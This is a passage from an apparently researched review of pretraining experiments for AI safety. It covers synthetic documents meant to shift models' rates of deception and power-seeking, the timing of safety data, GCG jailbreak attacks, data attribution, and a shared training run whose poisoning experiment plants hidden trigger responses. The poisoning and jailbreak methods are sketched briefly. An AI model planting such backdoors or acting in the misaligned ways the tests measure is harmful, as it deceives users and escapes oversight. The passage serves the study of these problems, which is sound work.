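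The post-training data were also poorly suited to the test, because their safety examples mainly concerned misuse, such as toxic requests, while the questions concern deception, power-seeking and loss of control. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. A developer who trained directly against the behaviours in the test might remove more of the remaining difference. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from another developer, scored 7.7% on the matched questions with the same system prompt, slightly lower than the model given aligned text.

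The differences persisted after fine-tuning on another 728 million tokens of harmless data, consisting of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept the misalignment rates they had at the end of post-training.

### Changes in capability

Tice and colleagues tested the post-trained models on seven benchmarks. The three not yet described are IFEval (following instructions), PopQA (factual recall) and CUTE (handling individual characters in text).

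| Model | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 85% | 35% | 66% | 62% | 11% | 33% | 49% |
| Filtered | 53% | 83% | 35% | 65% | 61% | 10% | 28% | 48% |
| Misaligned text added | 51% | 80% | 37% | 54% | 65% | 9% | 26% | 46% |
| Aligned text added | 51% | 74% | 30% | 55% | 62% | 10% | 31% | 45% |
| Filtered, aligned text added | 53% | 84% | 24% | 66% | 59% | 11% | 30% | 47% |

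Adding aligned text to the unfiltered data lowered the average benchmark score by 4 points, which the researchers describe as minor. But two benchmarks fell by 11 points each. ARC Easy dropped from 85% to 74%, and PIQA from 66% to 55%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The opposite-content control, which was given misaligned text, scored 54% on PIQA, so the aligned content can't be the main cause of the fall on that benchmark. The fifth model trained on the same aligned documents but scored 66% on PIQA and 84% on ARC Easy, so synthetic documents could be responsible for the lower scores only if their effect depended on the corpus also containing ordinary text about AI. It is hard to see why it would. The fifth model's large loss was on GSM8K, where it scored 24% compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Because the losses occur on different benchmarks in different models, they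 look more like variation between runs than a consistent effect of the documents.

Tice and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses. The developers of DCLM tuned it on several of these benchmarks, so adding almost any other text may lower the scores. The models with synthetic text throughout training also received their data in a different order, which may have changed their capability scores. The researchers could not measure variation between seeds because of the cost of pretraining.

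Elsewhere, the paper cites evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds as partial reassurance about relying on single runs. That evidence fits poorly with the idea that reshuffling explains the capability losses. If a new data order can change the ARC Easy score by 11 points, it might change a misalignment rate by a similar amount. That would hardly affect the comparison between 51% and 9%, but it would cast doubt on the difference between 45% and 31%.

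### Follow-up studies and criticism

As of late 2026, no independent team seems to have repeated the full pretraining experiment. Several related studies instead add synthetic documents between pretraining and post-training, which takes much less compute. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether the effects survive post-training. In one study, documents about a constitution (a written statement of how a model should behave) improved behaviour on held-out tests of AI agents, and the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning, and there were no clear gains on more realistic tests. A third found weaker effects when models had to resist active pressure.

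The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is sceptical of the wider hypothesis. It regards pretraining as a "minority influence" on a model's alignment and expects post-training to matter much more. The results in *Alignment Pretraining* partly support this view, since post-training reduced the difference between models trained on the two synthetic sets by more than two thirds. The results can't show how much of the difference would remain after heavier post-training with reinforcement learning.

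More seeds would at least show whether the remaining difference is real. Two more runs of each of the two synthetic-text models would cost about $140,000. At Chang and colleagues' noise level, this would reduce the standard error of the difference from 4.9 to 2.8 points. The 12-point post-training difference on the matched questions would then be about four standard errors from zero, and the 7-point difference on the held-out questions would be between two and three.

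## When safety data arrive and how much of them the model sees

In their main experiment, Tice and colleagues spread synthetic documents about AI systems throughout pretraining and midtraining. They also tested adding such documents only near the end, which would take far less compute because a developer could start from an existing model. Sam and colleagues varied the start time of the safety data from Safety Pretraining. In both timing experiments, a later start also meant less safety data.

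### The same safety data at four start times

Sam and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They introduced the safety data (rephrased text, refusals and moral education, with or without warning tags) at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text classed as safe, so the model that never got the safety data trained entirely on filtered text. Introducing the data at the start follows the original recipe of Maini and colleagues.

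They tested the models under ordinary sampling and under SafeBeam, the decoding method that discards partial answers likely to be followed by the warning tag. They also attacked them with GCG, the automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. The table lists the start times with the lowest attack success.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
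| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Under GCG attack | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Among the base models under ordinary sampling, the one trained without the safety data was the least safe. The result after fine-tuning is less settled than it appears in the table, because the recommended start for the safety data is 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining in the abstract but 0% or 20% in the conclusion. Only the 20% start is recommended in both.

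The error bands for ordinary sampling show variation across five rounds of sampled answers, not across five pretraining runs. One run took about 5,000 H100 GPU-hours, so repeating them all would have taken a lot of compute. At the noise level Chang and colleagues measured, a gap of less than about 10 points between two of these models could be due to chance.

### Why the best start time depends on decoding

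SafeBeam needs a model that predicts the warning tag well, and a model that has seen the tag since the start of training has had the most training at predicting it. Probes of the models' activations support this explanation, since they separated safe from unsafe web text best in the models trained with tags from the start.

Ordinary sampling does not use those predictions. The important measure is how readily the model continues a harmful request. Sam and colleagues suggest that learning from general, safe text first makes later safety training more durable.

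The pattern could also arise even if waiting had no benefit. Sam and colleagues describe the tagged documents as unsafe data, so a model that starts earlier is also trained to predict more unsafe text. SafeBeam can discard unsafe continuations, but ordinary sampling may output them. More tagged text could therefore help under SafeBeam and do harm under ordinary sampling, regardless of its timing.

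Neither account easily explains the GCG results. Under SafeBeam, the models with a 20% or 60% start resisted this attack significantly better than the model trained with the tag from the beginning. Learning the tag well evidently doesn't guarantee robustness against prompts optimised for a particular model.

### Start time and amount

Each model that got the safety data kept getting them until the end of training, so a later start shortened the period they covered.

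| Start of safety data | Training covered | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion tokens | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control the number of tokens from each source. The experiment with delayed token masking in medical text had the same problem. For SafeBeam, timing and amount are completely confounded, since the model that started earliest also saw the most tagged text. Under ordinary sampling, an intermediate start time worked best, so amount alone could explain the result only if more safety data helped up to a point and then did harm.

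The capability averages differ by at most 1.6 points, and much of that comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Without TriviaQA, the averages would be 41.3%, 41.2%, 40.5% and 41.1%. The rephrased text may have helped because it restored names and events that the filter had removed, or because a much larger model wrote it.

If the gain on TriviaQA were proportional to the amount of training that included the safety data, the model with the 60% start would have scored 8.7%. It scored 5.8%, no better than the model that never got the safety data. Perhaps a model of this size can recall facts only if it sees them early or many times, but a single run per start time isn't enough to rule out noise.

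### Raising the density to match the amount

A developer can make up for a late start by packing the safety text more densely. If T is the token budget, s is the fraction of training before the start and d is the share of safety text after it, the amount of safety text is:

A = d × (1 − s) × T

Suppose safety text makes up 10% (an invented figure) of the data whenever it is present. A model that gets safety text from the start of pretraining then trains on 60 billion safety tokens, and a model that gets it only after 60% of pretraining trains on 24 billion. Two more models complete a two-by-two design that varies the start time and the number of safety tokens separately.

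| | 24 billion safety tokens | 60 billion safety tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Start at 0%** | 4% density | 10% density |
| **Start at 60%** | 10% density | 25% density |

Comparing models within a column shows the effect of the start time at a fixed amount, and comparing them within a row shows the effect of the amount. The two models with 10% density reproduce the original comparison, in which both the start time and the amount change. The safety text for all four models should come from the same sources in the same proportions. At the speed Sam and colleagues report, the four runs would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 60,000 with three seeds each.

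If two models see the same total amount of safety data, the one that starts seeing it later must see it at a higher density. With 60 billion safety tokens, safety data makes up 25% of the late-start model's training text in the final phase, compared with 10% for the early-start model. The rest is ordinary text, and both models see 540 billion tokens of it over the whole of training. A difference between the models could come from the late start or from the abrupt change in the data.

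*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) suggests that the effect of a data share depends on when the data are introduced. The researchers introduced specialised data at different points between 12 and 105 billion tokens into pretraining, at shares of 10% to 80%. For code data, starting early with an 80% share gave the lowest loss on code, but high shares did harm after a late start, so raising the share did not reliably compensate for starting late. Safety data may behave differently, and a 25% share is much less extreme than 80%.

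If safety data continue until the end of training, any two of start time, density and amount determine the third. An experimenter who also chooses when the safety data stop can vary all three independently. With a density of 10%, a window of 240 billion tokens holds 24 billion safety tokens whether it covers the first 40% of training, the middle 40% or the last 40%. Moving the window keeps amount and density fixed, but it changes how much other text follows the safety data and the learning rate during the window.

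### Synthetic text about AI at three stages

Tice and colleagues used three schedules for their synthetic documents. In the main experiment, a model trained on about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens across pretraining and midtraining. Some other models trained on about 500 million, all in midtraining. Others trained on 500 million in an extra one-billion-token stage after midtraining, and the other half of that stage repeated midtraining text.

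The table gives misalignment rates on the questions with matching documents. Here the post-trained models got only instructions on how to answer, without the description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Without synthetic text, the base model's rate was 44.7% and the post-trained model's was 34.9%.

| When synthetic text was added | Share of text at that stage | Base, aligned text | Base, misaligned text | Post-trained, aligned text | Post-trained, misaligned text |
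|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 1% | 9.2% | 50.8% | 13.2% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 1% | 6.0% | 67.2% | 24.2% | 44.6% |
| Final stage only | 50% | 0.9% | 73.5% | 15.2% | 45.7% |

In the base models, text added later had a stronger effect in both directions, even though the late schedules used about a tenth as much text. After post-training, the aligned text worked best when it was included throughout training, almost as well when it was included in the final stage, and least well when it was included only in midtraining.

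The two late schedules are easier to compare because they used the same amount of synthetic text and started from the same pretrained checkpoint. Neither the amount of text nor chance differences in pretraining can therefore explain the 9-point gap after post-training. The average learning rate was also about the same, because the rate rose to 0.000225 and then fell to zero in both stages. But any of four other differences could account for the gap. In the final stage, the synthetic text was 50 times as concentrated and came last, the learning rate rose again after midtraining had brought it to zero, and the model trained on an extra billion tokens.

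Including the text throughout training, rather than only in midtraining, adds five billion synthetic tokens during pretraining. The post-trained rate fell from 24.2% to 13.2% with this change, but the model saw more of the text, saw some of it earlier, and came from a separate pretraining run. The 13.2% and 15.2% results differ in the amount, concentration and recency of the text, as well as in learning rate and pretraining run.

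### Recency and the learning rate

Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks every weight slightly at each step before applying the new update:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

Here w is a weight, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and u is the update computed from the current batch. What the model learned from a batch therefore fades as training continues, and fades faster when the learning rate is high. With the learning rates Tice and colleagues used and a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting, an update from the beginning of pretraining would shrink to about 14% of its original size by the end of midtraining, and one from the beginning of midtraining would shrink to about 87%. These figures don't account for later batches, which can also reinforce or overwrite what the model learned.

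The model forgets the last batches least, but they also change its weights very little because the learning rate is almost zero by then. The best position for safety data may therefore be somewhat before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured how well a finished model predicts each batch it trained on. Under schedules that lower the learning rate in steps, the model could do best on batches from well before the end. How its performance varied with a batch's position depended on the learning rate, weight decay and batch size together.

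In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the effect of adding curated data late in training on capability depended on the learning rate schedule. The researchers tested two schedules, each with and without more curated data in the last 10% of training. The extra data raised the score when the learning rate stayed constant and then dropped sharply over that last 10%, but slightly lowered the score when the learning rate fell gradually along a cosine curve. An experiment on data timing that uses only one schedule could therefore reach a conclusion that doesn't hold under another.

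The effects of text seen late in training do not necessarily last. Between the base and post-trained tests, misalignment rose by 4 points in the model given aligned text throughout, by 18 in the midtraining-only model and by 14 in the final-stage model. The two tests used different prompts, so the size of each rise is uncertain. The larger rises under the two late schedules are consistent with late learning being easier to undo, but the rise was smaller for the final stage than for midtraining only. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why late learning could be easier to undo. In its simplified network, pretraining picks up the strongest patterns first, and learns a specialised pattern only if the pretraining mix already includes specialised data.

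These opposing effects make it hard to predict how placing data last will bias a result. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) further trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on text about compassion. It acknowledges that the effect may be inflated because the model learned the text last, or smaller than if the text had been mixed in throughout pretraining.

### Similar results from a tenth of the text

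The final-stage result means that a developer could lower a finished base model's misalignment rate on this test without retraining it from scratch. The method uses 500 million synthetic tokens and one billion tokens of training, which should take only about 30 to 40 GPU-hours before post-training.

Late text isn't necessarily ten times as effective per token, because the effect may level off well below 500 million tokens. If so, 5.5 billion would add little at any stage. Tice and colleagues found that misalignment rates usually settled early in midtraining, which suggests that less text might have been enough. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* varies the amount from 1 million to 1 billion tokens at a single stage, always mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. This design can show where the effect levels off because stage and concentration stay fixed, though larger amounts still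 mean longer training.

The similar rates also don't establish that the two schedules work equally well. At Chang and colleagues' noise level, the 2-point difference has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the final-stage model could plausibly be anything from 12 points worse to 8 points better. The ranking of the two schedules changed with the other pretraining data. When Tice and colleagues added the aligned text to filtered data, the rate after post-training was 15.6% with the text throughout and 11.9% with the text in the final stage. Adding the text only in midtraining was again the worst, at 20.4%.

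The models may have reached similar rates in different ways. After post-training, misalignment differed between the models given aligned and misaligned text by 14 points when the text ran throughout training and by 31 when it came in the final stage. If the two kinds of text have equal and opposite effects, the AI's choice in the documents accounts for about 7 of the 22 points by which aligned text throughout training lowered misalignment, and about 15 of the 20 points in the final stage. The other 15 points for text throughout training would come from an effect that both kinds of document share, or from a difference between pretraining runs.

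The late schedules also help to interpret the capability losses. On ARC Easy, the model given aligned text throughout scored 11 points lower than the unfiltered model, but both late-schedule models scored only 2 points lower. The late models share the unfiltered model's pretraining, so the 11-point drop may come from the separate pretraining run rather than the aligned documents. On MMLU, the late models given aligned text did lose 6 points, while those given misaligned text on the same schedules lost at most 1.

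Some of the missing controls would take little compute. Running the final stage on ordinary midtraining text alone would measure the effect of the extra training and the second rise in the learning rate. Placing the same billion-token block at the beginning of midtraining would change recency while keeping amount and concentration fixed, and would require a new midtraining run of about 1,800 GPU-hours. Separating timing from amount over the whole of training would require another full run, with 500 million synthetic tokens spread thinly across pretraining and midtraining.

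## Ten experiments in one training run

Several of the controls missing from the earlier cases would each need a full pretraining run. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the compute needed per experiment by doing ten experiments in one run. Changing the training data in ten ways at once would normally make it impossible to tell which change caused which result. They argue that the results can still be attributed if each change is small and has its own outcome measure, and if no experiment affects another's outcome.

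They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, which took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or about 2,900 GPU-hours. They also made the same changes to the training data of models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

### What the researchers changed

| Experiment | Change to the training data | Modified tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Added texts about fictional entities | 26 million |
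| Mathematical reasoning | Added synthetic school mathematics problems | 180 million |
| Benchmark contamination | Added benchmark questions with their answers | 106 million |
| Memorisation patterns | Added conversations that end in secret tokens | 246 million |
| Verbatim memorisation | Removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages | 1.1 billion |
| Gaussian watermarks | Added random noise to the numbers that represent some of the text | 210 million |
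| Poisoning | Added texts that teach a hidden response to a trigger | 235 million |
| Forgetting curves | Replaced nine whole batches | 19 million |
| News articles | Added articles with varying amounts of repetition | 152 million |
| Random replacement | Swapped in other text from the same corpus | 1.5 billion |

By Bordt and Pawelczyk's count, the experiments together modified 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the training data. About 2.6 billion of those tokens were ordinary text from a part of the same corpus that the run would not otherwise have reached, so they had much the same effect as a partial reshuffle. Only about 1.15 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the total, differed in kind from the original text. Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results from the main run for the last two experiments in the table.

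Each insertion replaced original text, which kept the token budget constant. In most experiments, the researchers spread the insertions evenly over training.

### The matched baseline

The baseline was OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. The experimental model had the same architecture and initial weights, and it trained on the same batches in the same order, apart from the modified text. It also followed the original learning rate schedule for the first 90,000 of 100,000 training steps. For the last 10,000 steps, the learning rate of both models fell to zero. The researchers had to train the baseline only for those last steps, because a checkpoint from step 90,000 was already available.

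The two models were more closely matched than those in most filtering experiments. Deleting a document shifts the contents of every later batch, whereas replacing text in place left about 98% of the tokens where they were. They therefore shared most of their chance effects. Their training losses still rose and fell together from batch to batch after 70% of training. In a check of the first ten steps, reshuffling the data seemed to change the loss more than including the experiments did.

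General performance hardly changed. The final validation loss was 2.6088 for the baseline and 2.6100 for the experimental model. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the researchers kept out of the training data, accuracy was 55.51% without the experiments and 55.15% with them, a difference of 36 questions. The choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about half a percentage point. The comparison may slightly understate any loss in performance, because the held-out questions came from the same seven benchmarks as those in the contamination experiment, and training on the contaminated questions could have made up for a small loss elsewhere.

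### Replicating five earlier results

Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, one of them led by Bordt, that had used separate training runs. If the experiments had interfered badly with one another, some of the earlier results should not have replicated.

In the contamination experiment, the benefit of seeing a question and its answer during training was about 1 percentage point after four repetitions and 19 points after 144. To test poisoning, the researchers used 0.1% of the data to teach the model to repeat its prompt whenever the prompt contained a certain string of unusual characters. They used another 0.01% to teach it to answer a different string with gibberish. The model learned both behaviors, and without the strings it behaved much like the baseline.

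Rare secret tokens were the easiest to detect as memorised, and increasing the number of copies from one to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk. The model completed 74.4% of the 1,000 removed passages word for word, although no exact copy remained in its training data. Many of these passages were software licences and other standard text, which a model can learn from near copies. In the forgetting experiment, the model predicted a replaced batch much better just after training on it, but most of this gain later disappeared.

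Bordt and Pawelczyk call these conceptual replications, meaning that they reproduced the pattern of each earlier result but not its exact size. In the original study of removed passages, a different model completed about 40% of them. The figure of 74.4% in the combined run is probably higher because of the model and the choice of passages, but the other nine experiments could also have contributed. If combining the experiments had weakened one of the effects by a fifth, the replication would still have counted as successful. The replications are therefore good evidence that the experiments did not greatly disturb one another, but only weak evidence against smaller disturbances.

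The new experiments also produced clear effects. Replacing 0.09% of the data with mathematics problems raised accuracy from 39.2% to 99.6% on one-step problems and from 4.8% to 9.1% on ten-step problems. In the knowledge experiment, an algorithm tested the model on the fictional facts every 1,000 steps, then added more of the texts if the model was behind a target and fewer if it was ahead. This makes interference from another experiment harder to detect. If another experiment made the facts harder to learn, the algorithm might compensate by inserting more texts, leaving the final knowledge score unchanged, so the researcher has to compare both the score and the number of inserted texts.

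### Independence and the no-interference assumption

Write Yᵢ(S) for the outcome of experiment i in a run that includes the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

Yᵢ({i}) and Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of other experiments. In words, the result of an experiment depends on whether that experiment is in the run, and not on which others are. The definition refers to distributions because the outcome of any one run also depends on its seed. If the condition holds, a researcher can estimate the effect of experiment i by comparing a run that includes all the experiments with a run that includes none.

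The condition is closely related to the no-interference assumption in causal inference, which says that one subject's outcome doesn't depend on which treatment the other subjects get. Vaccine trials can violate it. If half of a village gets a vaccine, the other half may also fall ill less often because fewer people can infect them, so comparing the two halves understates the vaccine's effect. In a shared training run, the experiments are the subjects, and the assumption is that one experiment's outcome doesn't depend on what the others change.

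Independence is stricter than the absence of an interaction. Suppose one set of documents raises a score by 5 points, another raises it by 3, and together they raise it by 8. The effects are additive, so there is no interaction. But the score changes by 5 points with the first set alone and by 8 with both, so the two experiments are not independent with respect to that score.

Checking the definition directly for ten experiments would take a full factorial design of 1,024 pretraining runs, which would defeat the purpose.

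### Testing for dependence with short runs

Bordt and Pawelczyk instead look for dependence in advance with short runs that start from a partly trained model. They call this continual pretraining dependence testing.

1. They took the OLMo-2-1B checkpoint at step 100,000, which had seen 210 billion tokens.
2. They trained it for 100 more steps, or about 210 million tokens, with one experiment's data in place of about 1% of the text.
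3. They measured the outcome of every experiment, not only the one whose data they had added, and subtracted the value for the model without the data. This gave one row of a matrix.
4. They went back to the original checkpoint and did the same for each of the other experiments.
5. They did one more run with the data of all the experiments together, which replaced about 10% of the text and gave the bottom row.

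The following matrix covers three experiments, which add synthetic refusals, toxic forum posts and texts about fictional facts. Its numbers are invented and are in percentage points or points on a toxicity scale.

| Text added | Refusal of harmful requests | Toxicity | Accuracy on fictional facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic refusals | +12 | −3 | 0 |
| Toxic forum posts | −4 | +8 | 0 |
| Fictional facts | 0 | 0 | +20 |
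| All three | +5 | +4 | +20 |

The diagonal entries (+12, +8 and +20) are the effects the researcher wants to measure. If we ignore noise, the off-diagonal entries show that the forum posts also lower refusal by 4 points and the refusals also lower toxicity by 3.

If the effects on refusal were additive, all three texts together would raise it by 12 − 4 + 0 = 8 points. They actually raise it by 5, so an interaction accounts for the −3 difference. A researcher who put all three experiments into one pretraining run and found effects of the same size would report that synthetic refusals raise refusal by 5 points, when by themselves they raise it by 12. The fictional facts could share a run with either of the other two, but the refusals and the forum posts need separate runs or a factorial design.

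### What the test found

To check that the test could detect dependence, the researchers first tried it on ten benchmarks that were likely to overlap. They added the answers to one benchmark at a time and measured accuracy on all ten. Training on the answers to ARC Easy raised accuracy on ARC Challenge by 6.2 points, and many other pairs of benchmarks also showed large effects. Adding the answers to all ten benchmarks at once raised accuracy on each benchmark more, on average, than adding only its own answers.

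They then tested the experiments themselves, except for verbatim memorisation. No off-diagonal entry was statistically significant, and the bottom row was close to the diagonal. The results were similar with a checkpoint ten times further into training, and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The mathematics data had much less effect on the simplest problems in the larger models, however, because those models could already solve most of them. The gain was 45.4 points in the smallest of the three models, 18.2 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.6 in the 13-billion-parameter model. When a score is near its maximum, other experiments also have little room to raise it, so the test is less sensitive to that kind of dependence.

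### Combinations that single rows miss

Each single-experiment row shows how one experiment's data affect another experiment's outcome when the other experiment is absent, but independence is defined for runs that include both. The difference matters if, for example, a model never refuses anything until it is trained on synthetic refusals. Forum posts alone then can't lower its refusal rate, so their row shows no effect on that rate, even if they would halve the effect of the synthetic refusals in a shared run.

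The bottom row includes every experiment, so it would reveal this unless opposite effects cancel in that one combination. For example, if one experiment weakens the effect of the refusals by 3 points and another strengthens it by 3, the bottom row matches the diagonal even though neither experiment is independent of the refusals.

Testing the experiments in pairs would catch most such cases. Nine experiments form 36 pairs, and a run of 100 steps takes about 0.1% of the compute of the full run, or 3 GPU-hours. Testing all the pairs would take a little over 100 GPU-hours, plus the time for measuring the outcomes. Even testing all 512 combinations would take only about half as much training compute as the full run.

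### Short training as a stand-in

The more serious limitation is that 100 steps may not predict what happens over 100,000. The mathematics experiment used about 2 million tokens in the dependence test and 180 million in the full run. The short test partly makes up for this by packing the data more densely, but it would still miss an effect that builds up slowly. The researchers got similar results for the benchmarks with 50, 100 and 500 steps, but they inserted the same amount of text each time, and 500 steps is only 0.5% of the full run.

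Testing data only late in training can be misleading, as the synthetic documents about AI systems show. After post-training, the model that Tice and colleagues had given misaligned text throughout was less misaligned than the unfiltered model, while the models given such text only near the end were more misaligned. A short test on a late checkpoint would have predicted the wrong sign for the effect of including the text throughout training.

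The test was unsuitable for the verbatim memorisation experiment, which depends on certain passages being absent from all of training. The checkpoint had already been trained on them many times, so leaving them out for another 100 steps has no significant effect on what the model has memorised. Bordt and Pawelczyk suggest that the problem may extend to other phenomena that depend on the whole distribution of the training data.

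### Non-significant entries

To judge which entries were larger than chance would produce, the researchers trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without any interventions and measured every outcome every 100 steps. They counted an effect as significant only if it exceeded the range between the highest and lowest of the 20 values for that outcome. For example, if an outcome varies by 4 points without any intervention, a dependence of 3 points isn't significant.

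These intervals are probably cautious. A matrix for nine experiments has 72 off-diagonal entries, and exact 95% intervals would flag three or four of them by chance. If the researchers used the same rule for this matrix, the absence of any flagged entry suggests that the intervals are wider than necessary. Wider intervals reduce false alarms but make a real dependence easier to miss. The positive control doesn't rule out such misses, because a 6.2-point effect between two sets of school science questions is much easier to detect than a 1-point effect between less similar tasks.

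Researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, as they should when claiming that filtering does not harm capability. A dependence of 2 points may be acceptable when the expected effect is 20 points, but probably not when it is 5.

### Safety filters and the size of a change

Bordt and Pawelczyk say their method of combining experiments works best when the outcome is highly sensitive to a small change in the data. This is because a change to a large part of the data may alter the model's overall behaviour and so affect the other experiments. They also advise care when combining two experiments that target similar behaviours.

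Many safety filters fail the first condition. The keyword filter in the biology experiment removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the word list for text about AI removed 9.30%. A filter that removes 5% to 10% of a corpus changes three to six times as much text as all ten experiments together, or 9 to 18 times as much without the ordinary replacement text, which barely changed the data mix. In short runs with a single experiment's data, validation loss began to rise slightly when the share of modified text reached 5%. Those runs introduced the new text abruptly, so a filter applied from the start of training might do less harm. No one has shown that experiments stay independent with changes this large.

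A filter can also interfere with the other experiments by deleting their data. For example, a biology keyword filter applied after synthetic refusals were added would remove some of the refusals that name a pathogen. An experiment that adds biology papers could also restore what the filter took out. Bordt and Pawelczyk dealt with the same problem in the verbatim memorisation experiment by searching the data of all the other experiments for the removed passages. Anyone who combines a filter with other experiments should check for both problems.

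The usual form of dependence testing can't rule out interactions between a filter and the other experiments, because a filter, like the verbatim memorisation experiment, works through the absence of text. A researcher could instead start the short runs from two checkpoints, one pretrained with the filter and one without it. O'Brien and colleagues have released such a pair. The researcher could then add another experiment's data to both and compare the two changes in that experiment's outcome, which would show whether its effect depends on the filter. This is a two-by-two design in which both filter conditions already exist, though each comes from a single pretraining run.

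### Refusal, toxicity and other shared outcomes

The second warning clearly applies to refusal and toxicity. A model that declines a hostile request also produces less toxic text, so training on refusals can lower a toxicity score without changing what the model would write if it complied. Toxic forum posts may also affect refusal. In the 4chan experiments, training on them made models better at recognising toxic statements, which could help a model learn what to refuse.

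The changes in Safety Pretraining were all meant to lower the attack success rate, so a shared run would give only one rate for all of them combined. The ten-experiment method can't replace a factorial design here because it avoids confounding only when each experiment has its own outcome, such as the response to one trigger or the answers to questions about one fictional entity.

The synthetic documents about AI systems are an intermediate case. They made up only about 1% of the training tokens, and the outcome measured was the action an AI would take in a given scenario. They could probably share a run with mathematics problems or fictional facts, but combining them with synthetic refusals would be risky because both describe how an AI assistant should behave. Post-training also substantially changes refusals and choices of action, so a dependence test for them should include a short round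 of post-training after each short run.

A shared run also means that a loss spike or an unusual seed would affect all ten results, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation. But repeating the run helps all ten experiments. Three seeds of the shared run would take about 8,600 GPU-hours, not counting baselines, compared with about 86,000 for three seeds of each experiment separately.

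### Randomising within one model

Safety researchers could also borrow the contamination experiment's method of comparing groups within one model. The researchers divided the benchmark questions into groups that appeared 0, 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. Any general weakness of the model affected all the groups, so it couldn't explain the difference between them. This works only if the groups are comparable. In one part of the experiment, the effect was still significant at the end of training for questions repeated four times but not for some that had appeared more often. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the groups differed before any contamination.

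A filter experiment could use the same idea. A developer might list 200 hazardous topics, filter out text about a randomly chosen 100 of them, and compare the finished model's accuracy on questions about the filtered and unfiltered topics. Repeated text, replacement text and the seed would affect both sets of questions in roughly the same way, so the developer wouldn't need a second model. But the model would still learn some of the knowledge needed for the filtered topics from text about the unfiltered ones. Because of this interference between topics, the comparison would probably understate the effect of filtering all 200. The developer could estimate the interference by checking whether accuracy fell more on filtered topics whose most closely related topics were also filtered.

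## Tracing a behaviour to its training data and testing the result

Most of the experiments so far start with a planned change to the data. Researchers can also start from a behaviour a model already shows, estimate which training documents caused it, change those documents and train again. The estimating step is called data attribution. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines its goal as predicting how the result of training would change if some examples were removed. If attribution worked well, a developer could remove the few documents that cause a behaviour instead of a whole topic, which would change fewer other things at the same time.

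### Influence scores

The influence of a document is the difference that removing it makes to some measurement of the trained model. Measuring this directly would take one training run per document, and the effect of a single document would usually be lost in the noise between seeds. Influence functions estimate it from one trained model:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f(θ) is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a toxic reply, L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, and ∇ is the gradient. A training step on z moves the weights in the direction −∇L(z, θ), and the formula estimates how much that movement raises f. The matrix H describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks movements that would quickly raise the loss on the other documents. A positive score predicts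 that giving z slightly more weight in training would strengthen the behaviour, and a negative score predicts that doing so would weaken it.

Suppose a model has two weights, and f rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and doesn't depend on the second. A document pulls the first weight up by 2 and the second by 5, but only the pull on the first affects the document's score. If the curvature is 1 in both directions, the score is 2. If the curvature for the first weight is 4, the score is 0.5.

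For a language model, H is too large to invert, so researchers approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC. The score also describes a tiny change near the finished model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that such scores don't capture how a document affected the model earlier in training and can't distinguish its effect in pretraining from its effect in fine-tuning.

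A high score is therefore a hypothesis about a cause. A forum post might score highly for toxicity because it contains insults, because it discusses the same group of people as the test prompts, or because it has the same short-reply format. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists a text's structure, source and shared wording as properties that can all produce the same score. It also cites research in which the documents with the most influence on a factual answer did not state the fact. Source, topic and tone were confounded in the 4chan experiment too, and ranking the documents doesn't separate them, so the researcher still has to change one property and retrain.

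### Replaying part of a training run

Full retraining for every hypothesis would take too much compute. *Rewriting History* describes a cheaper recipe for models whose checkpoints and training data are public:

1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour at a particular checkpoint.
2. Search the text that the model saw just before that checkpoint for documents that match the questions.
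3. Edit or replace those documents, return to the earlier checkpoint and repeat that stretch of training. The optimiser state, the learning rate, the other documents and their order stay the same.

The researchers applied this method to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, replaying 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. They found the documents by searching for matching words or similar meanings, though they could also have used influence scores.

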